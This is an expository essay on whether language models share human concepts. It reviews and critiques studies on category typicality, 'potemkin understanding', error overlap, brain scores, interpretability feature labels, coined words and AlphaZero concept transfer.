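A model's answers can give different pictures of its concepts, depending on the kind of question. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) describes a model that answered three kinds of question about the same things. Similarities calculated from its answers about each thing's features accounted for 78 percent of the variation in similarities from people's odd-one-out choices. Similarities based on its ratings of how alike two things were accounted for only 14 percent. People's answers to the different kinds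 of question were much more consistent than the model's. Someone who used only one kind of question could have concluded that the model's concepts were very similar to people's or hardly similar at all.

A table of distances may also misdescribe how people judge similarity. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's finding that similarity judgments are asymmetric. People may say that a pony is very like a horse but hesitate to say that a horse is very like a pony. The distance between two points is the same in both directions, so no arrangement of points can reproduce this asymmetry.

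### Typical and untypical birds

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) used this finding to test whether models match people on the boundaries of categories, on what is typical within them, or on both. They collected ratings of 1,049 items in 34 categories from three classic studies, including McCloskey and Glucksberg's, and examined more than 40 models whose internal states anyone can record.

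To test category boundaries, the researchers used a program to sort each model's representations of the items into as many clusters as there were human categories. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (a perfect match), the average score was about 0.45 for the models' basic representations of the words and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. To test typicality, they checked whether the items whose representations were closest to that of the category name, such as "robin" to "bird", were the ones people rated most typical. Most of the rank correlations were below 0.2. BERT, an older and much smaller type of model, did better than most on both tests, scoring up to 0.60 for boundaries and 0.38 for typicality.

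Shani and colleagues conclude that models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss much of their internal structure. This may be right, but the two tests also differ in method. The boundary test compares items with each other, while the typicality test compares them with the category name. "Bird" also occurs in phrases such as "bird flu" and "bird's-eye view", which could pull its representation away from those of actual birds. A model might therefore place robins at the centre of the bird category and still score low on typicality. It would have been fairer to also measure each item's distance from the centre of its category.

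The paper also reports that models organize items more efficiently than people do, giving up nuance for compactness. It measures efficiency partly by how close a group's items are to its centre. But the clustering program chooses groups to be as tight as possible, so the models' groups had a built-in advantage over human categories.

### Defining a word and using it

A teacher can check whether a pupil understands what a haiku is by asking for a definition and perhaps an example or two. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works. Any small set of answers fits many rules, as with plus and quus, but people misunderstand things in only a few of the possible ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get the definition wrong and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. If a set of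 questions catches every misunderstanding that people actually have, a person who answers them all correctly must understand the concept. But a model might misunderstand it in a way that no person does, so it could answer the same questions correctly without understanding the concept.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. The researchers then asked the models to use the concepts they had defined correctly, by recognizing examples, writing their own and editing given ones. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't rhyme. The researchers called this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine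 the Great.

The paper gives failure rates of 0.55 for recognizing examples, 0.40 for writing them and 0.40 for editing. The models answered about 27 percent of the recognition questions wrong. The researchers doubled that error rate so that random guessing, which would be wrong half the time on yes-or-no questions, would count as 1. A forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, criticizes this doubling but then halves all three figures, although the researchers doubled only the first.

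The post makes a better objection, which is that there was no comparison with people. Students often memorize a definition for an exam without being able to apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues reply to a similar worry by giving examples of mistakes that no person who understood the concept would make, but this doesn't tell us how often people who can recite a definition make them. (The Athenians whom Socrates questioned about courage had the opposite difficulty.)

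Another of their tests needs no human standard. They asked a model for an example of a concept, or for something that was not an example, and then asked it separately whether the result was one. Models contradicted themselves in about 11 percent of cases overall. GPT-4o did so in 32 percent, and o3-mini, which works through a problem before answering, in less than 2 percent. McCloskey and Glucksberg found that people contradict themselves too, but mostly about borderline cases, and whether two words rhyme is seldom borderline. On the shared-concept view, it is hard to say which concept GPT-4o had grasped if its own answers didn't follow any one rule. But all the models in this study are now old, and o3-mini's low rate suggests that language models won't always be incoherent in this way.

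### Making the same mistakes

Two people who see things the same way should tend to make mistakes about the same things. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested this with newer models. They showed 45 vision and language models 80 silhouettes of objects and asked which of 16 kinds of object each one was. Ten people had already done the same task.

The researchers measured how much errors overlap beyond what accuracy alone would produce. Suppose Anna and a model each recognize 90 outlines out of 100. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect both to be right on 81 and both wrong on 1, for a total of 82 matches. If they fail on six of the same outlines, they match on 92. The score is the excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess, or (92 − 82)/(100 − 82), about 0.56. It would be 1 if they failed on exactly the same ten.

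Thirty-four of the 45 models were more accurate than the people, but only four of these shared people's errors as much as people shared one another's. The best of the four was Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in 2026. The estimates are rough because there were so few outlines, but they show that a model can give the right name more often than Ben and still be less like Anna than he is. Which models seemed most human also depended on the task. For example, the image network that agreed best with people about which colours were alike was only average at picking the odd object out.

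*Aligned Machine* (2026) also found partial agreement. Models that handle both images and text agreed with people in 58.5 to 63.5 percent of comparisons between images. They agreed less often when a comparison involved text, and on purely verbal comparisons some agreed with people less than half the time.

Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, had students and models rate 240 sentences on 40 questions, such as how sarcastic each sentence was. The sentences included idioms and slang such as "This food is gas". GPT-4's ratings correlated with the students' at roughly 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the kind of sentence. When the researchers used the ratings to measure how similar the sentences were to each other, the correlations fell to about 0.5 to 0.85. Larger versions of Google's Gemma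 model matched the students no better than a smaller one did.

Bollepally and colleagues suggest that similar answers may come from different underlying representations. Their data can't show this, because they calculated both results from the ratings and never recorded the models' internal states. They also averaged the ratings over all the sentences of one kind before the first comparison but not before the second. Averaging removes a lot of noise, so we would expect a higher correlation in the first comparison even if the underlying representations didn't differ.

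### Comparisons with the brain

Researchers can record people's internal states too, though only crudely. Functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, measures changes in blood flow that accompany activity in small regions of the brain. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues review 25 studies that compare such recordings with language models, and 22 of them use much the same method. For instance, people in a scanner read or listen to a story, and the researchers give the model the same story. They then calculate the weights that best predict each small region's activity from the model's internal activity. The correlation between the predicted and recorded activity is the model's *brain score*.

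A high score shows that the model's activity contains information that helps predict the brain's. It doesn't show that the two have the same structure, because the weights can pick out whatever is useful and ignore the rest. If a brain region responded only to word length, a model could score well by representing word length somewhere in its activity, however strangely it represented meaning.

Several of the studies found that larger models have higher brain scores, and López-Cardona and colleagues think the evidence overall supports convergence between models and brains. But a larger model also provides more numbers to fit to the brain data. When Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size, the larger models' advantage shrank or reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, already scored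 nearly as well as models trained on billions. Further training made the models better at predicting text but not at predicting brain activity. If brain scores measured how well a model had captured reality, they should presumably have kept rising.

Comparing tables of similarities leaves less room for this sort of fitting. Using brain scans of people looking at photographs, Du and colleagues found that the similarities from Gemini's choices matched brain activity about 85 percent as well as those from people's choices did. The similarities from GPT-3.5's choices matched it about 60 percent as well. The model that had received images was therefore closer to the brain than the one that had read only descriptions, at least when people were looking at pictures.

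### What the label "dog" leaves out

Researchers who look inside a network often name the features they find. A *feature* is a unit, or a weighted combination of units, whose activity seems to track something in the input. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. If these are all photographs of dogs, they call it the "dog" feature.

Suppose a feature in a network responds to a dark, wet nose pointing at the camera. The network processes 100,000 photographs, of which 2,000 contain a dog. The 20 that activate the feature most are all of dogs, but only because people like to photograph dogs from very close up. The label "dog" fits those 20 perfectly, but the feature is active for 1,000 photographs, 400 of dogs and 600 of foxes, seals, bears and a few toys. When it is active, there is only a 40 percent chance that the picture contains a dog.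 It also misses 1,600 of the 2,000 photographs of dogs, because the dogs are asleep, far away or facing in another direction.

This happens with real networks. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) that the sentences which most activated a unit could suggest one simple concept in one collection of texts and a quite different one in another. The labels that Du and colleagues gave to their dimensions need similar care, because they chose one label for each dimension but acknowledged that every dimension reflected several attributes.

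Researchers can test the label on inputs that played no part in choosing it. Someone who knows only the label predicts which new photographs will activate the feature, and the researchers count how often the predictions are right. The new photographs should include some that activate the feature weakly and some of dogs that don't activate it at all, since using another 20 of those that activate it most would repeat the original mistake. They should also include cases where two possible labels lead to different predictions. For example, photographs of a dog from behind and a seal from the front would help show whether "dog" or "wet nose" fits the feature better.

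These tests show what activates a feature, but not what the network does with it. To find that out, researchers can set the feature to zero when the network is shown a dog and see whether it stops answering "dog", or raise it when the network is shown a car and see whether it starts to. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic greatly amplified a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that they had labelled "Golden Gate Bridge", and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature had something to do with the bridge. But such a large increase puts a network into a state it would never normally reach, so its behaviour may not show what the feature usually does. Switching a feature off can also mislead, because the output won't change if other features do the same job.

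Interventions also help with Fodor's problem, which Landau and Keren raise about networks. Suppose a feature is active for dogs and for badly lit horses, but when researchers switch it on, the network predicts barking and leashes and never hooves. The network then uses the feature as a sign of a dog, which gives us some reason to call its response to the horse a mistake. This rules out some labels but still leaves more than one, since a feature for wolves or toy dogs might have much the same effects.

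### Concepts that have no name

A feature may track something that is useful to a network but that people have never had a reason to name. Even the nearest English word will then be wrong. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people should coin new words for machine concepts they need to learn and for human concepts they want to teach machines. A good new word should be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative.

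Hewitt and colleagues showed how to add such a word to a language model. A model represents each word it can read as a list of numbers. They added a new word and adjusted only its numbers until instructions containing the word produced the kind of answer they wanted. One of their new words controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied.

Hewitt and colleagues can directly set what a new word does inside a model, a power that Locke's emperor Augustus lacked over the Romans. But people who read the word will still form their own ideas of it from examples. The researchers' demonstrations also used concepts that English can already express, such as the length of an answer, so they show that a coined word can control a model but not yet that it can teach people something new.

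A study of chess comes closer to that. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games, and became far stronger than any person. Lisa Schut and colleagues, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), looked in its internal activity for concepts that human players might lack. They searched for patterns that distinguished the line of play AlphaZero preferred from the alternatives it considered.

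They then discarded most of the candidates. They kept a candidate only if another network could learn it from examples well enough to choose AlphaZero's moves in new positions. The pattern also had to fit AlphaZero's games better than it fit games between people, since otherwise chess players probably already knew it.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles. Nobody gave them names or definitions for the concepts, so they had to learn from examples, much as Wittgenstein thought people learn the word "game".

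Four players is a small sample, and they might have improved partly through practice or by getting used to AlphaZero's style. Even if they did learn from the examples, each may have formed a different idea that gave the right move in those puzzles. If they had coined a word for one of the concepts, they could have used it successfully with each other while attaching different ideas to it, like Locke's observers of gold.

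### Where machines are easier to compare, and where they are harder

Researchers can ask a model to judge the same three objects a thousand times, starting afresh each time, whereas Ben would remember his earlier answers. They have also collected several thousand colour ratings from GPT-4, a task that would exhaust any one person. They can copy a model exactly, record all its internal activity if its developer allows access, change one feature in the copy and see which answers change. For ethical and practical reasons, Anna can do almost none of this with Ben.

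On the other hand, a language model lacks much of what lets Anna make guesses about Ben. Ben has eyes and nerves like hers, and he learned the word "horse" in a similar way, from people who pointed at horses and corrected him. The model has no nose to smell a horse with, has never had to avoid one, and learned the word mostly from what people have written.

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from four models, two from OpenAI and two from Google. Some questions were about feelings and associations, such as how exciting a word was. Others asked how far people experience a thing through a particular sense, or through actions with a particular part of the body. For each model and each type of rating, the researchers checked whether the model's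 ratings were less similar to individual people's ratings than those people's ratings were to one another.

| Type of rating | Comparisons | No evidence that the model was less similar |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings, imagery and other non-bodily ratings | 28 | 16 |
| Senses | 24 | 4 |
| Bodily actions | 20 | 2 |

The models differed most from people on ratings connected with bodily action. Models trained on images as well as text were closer to people on ratings connected with vision. This fits the idea that a concept depends partly on the senses and limbs of whoever has it, but a missing sense may matter less than one would expect. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people with little or no sight from birth understood colour words much as sighted people do. These people had other senses, however, and could ask about what they were touching.

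Another difficulty is that language models learn to write as people do. If Ben says that a wet horse smells strong, Anna has some reason to think he has smelled one. A model would probably produce the same sentence because people have written it so often, whether or not the model had anything like Anna's idea of the smell. Its sentences about horses are therefore weaker evidence of a match than the same sentences from Ben.

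Recording a model's internal states can compensate for this to some extent, because researchers don't have to rely on the model's output. But the human side of the comparison is still mostly hidden. Researchers can read every number in an open model while it processes the word "horse", but they can get only a blurred picture of the blood flow in Anna's brain as she reads the same word. Even with a complete record of the model, they would have nearly as much trouble finding out what Anna's concept of a horse is as Anna has finding out what Ben's is.
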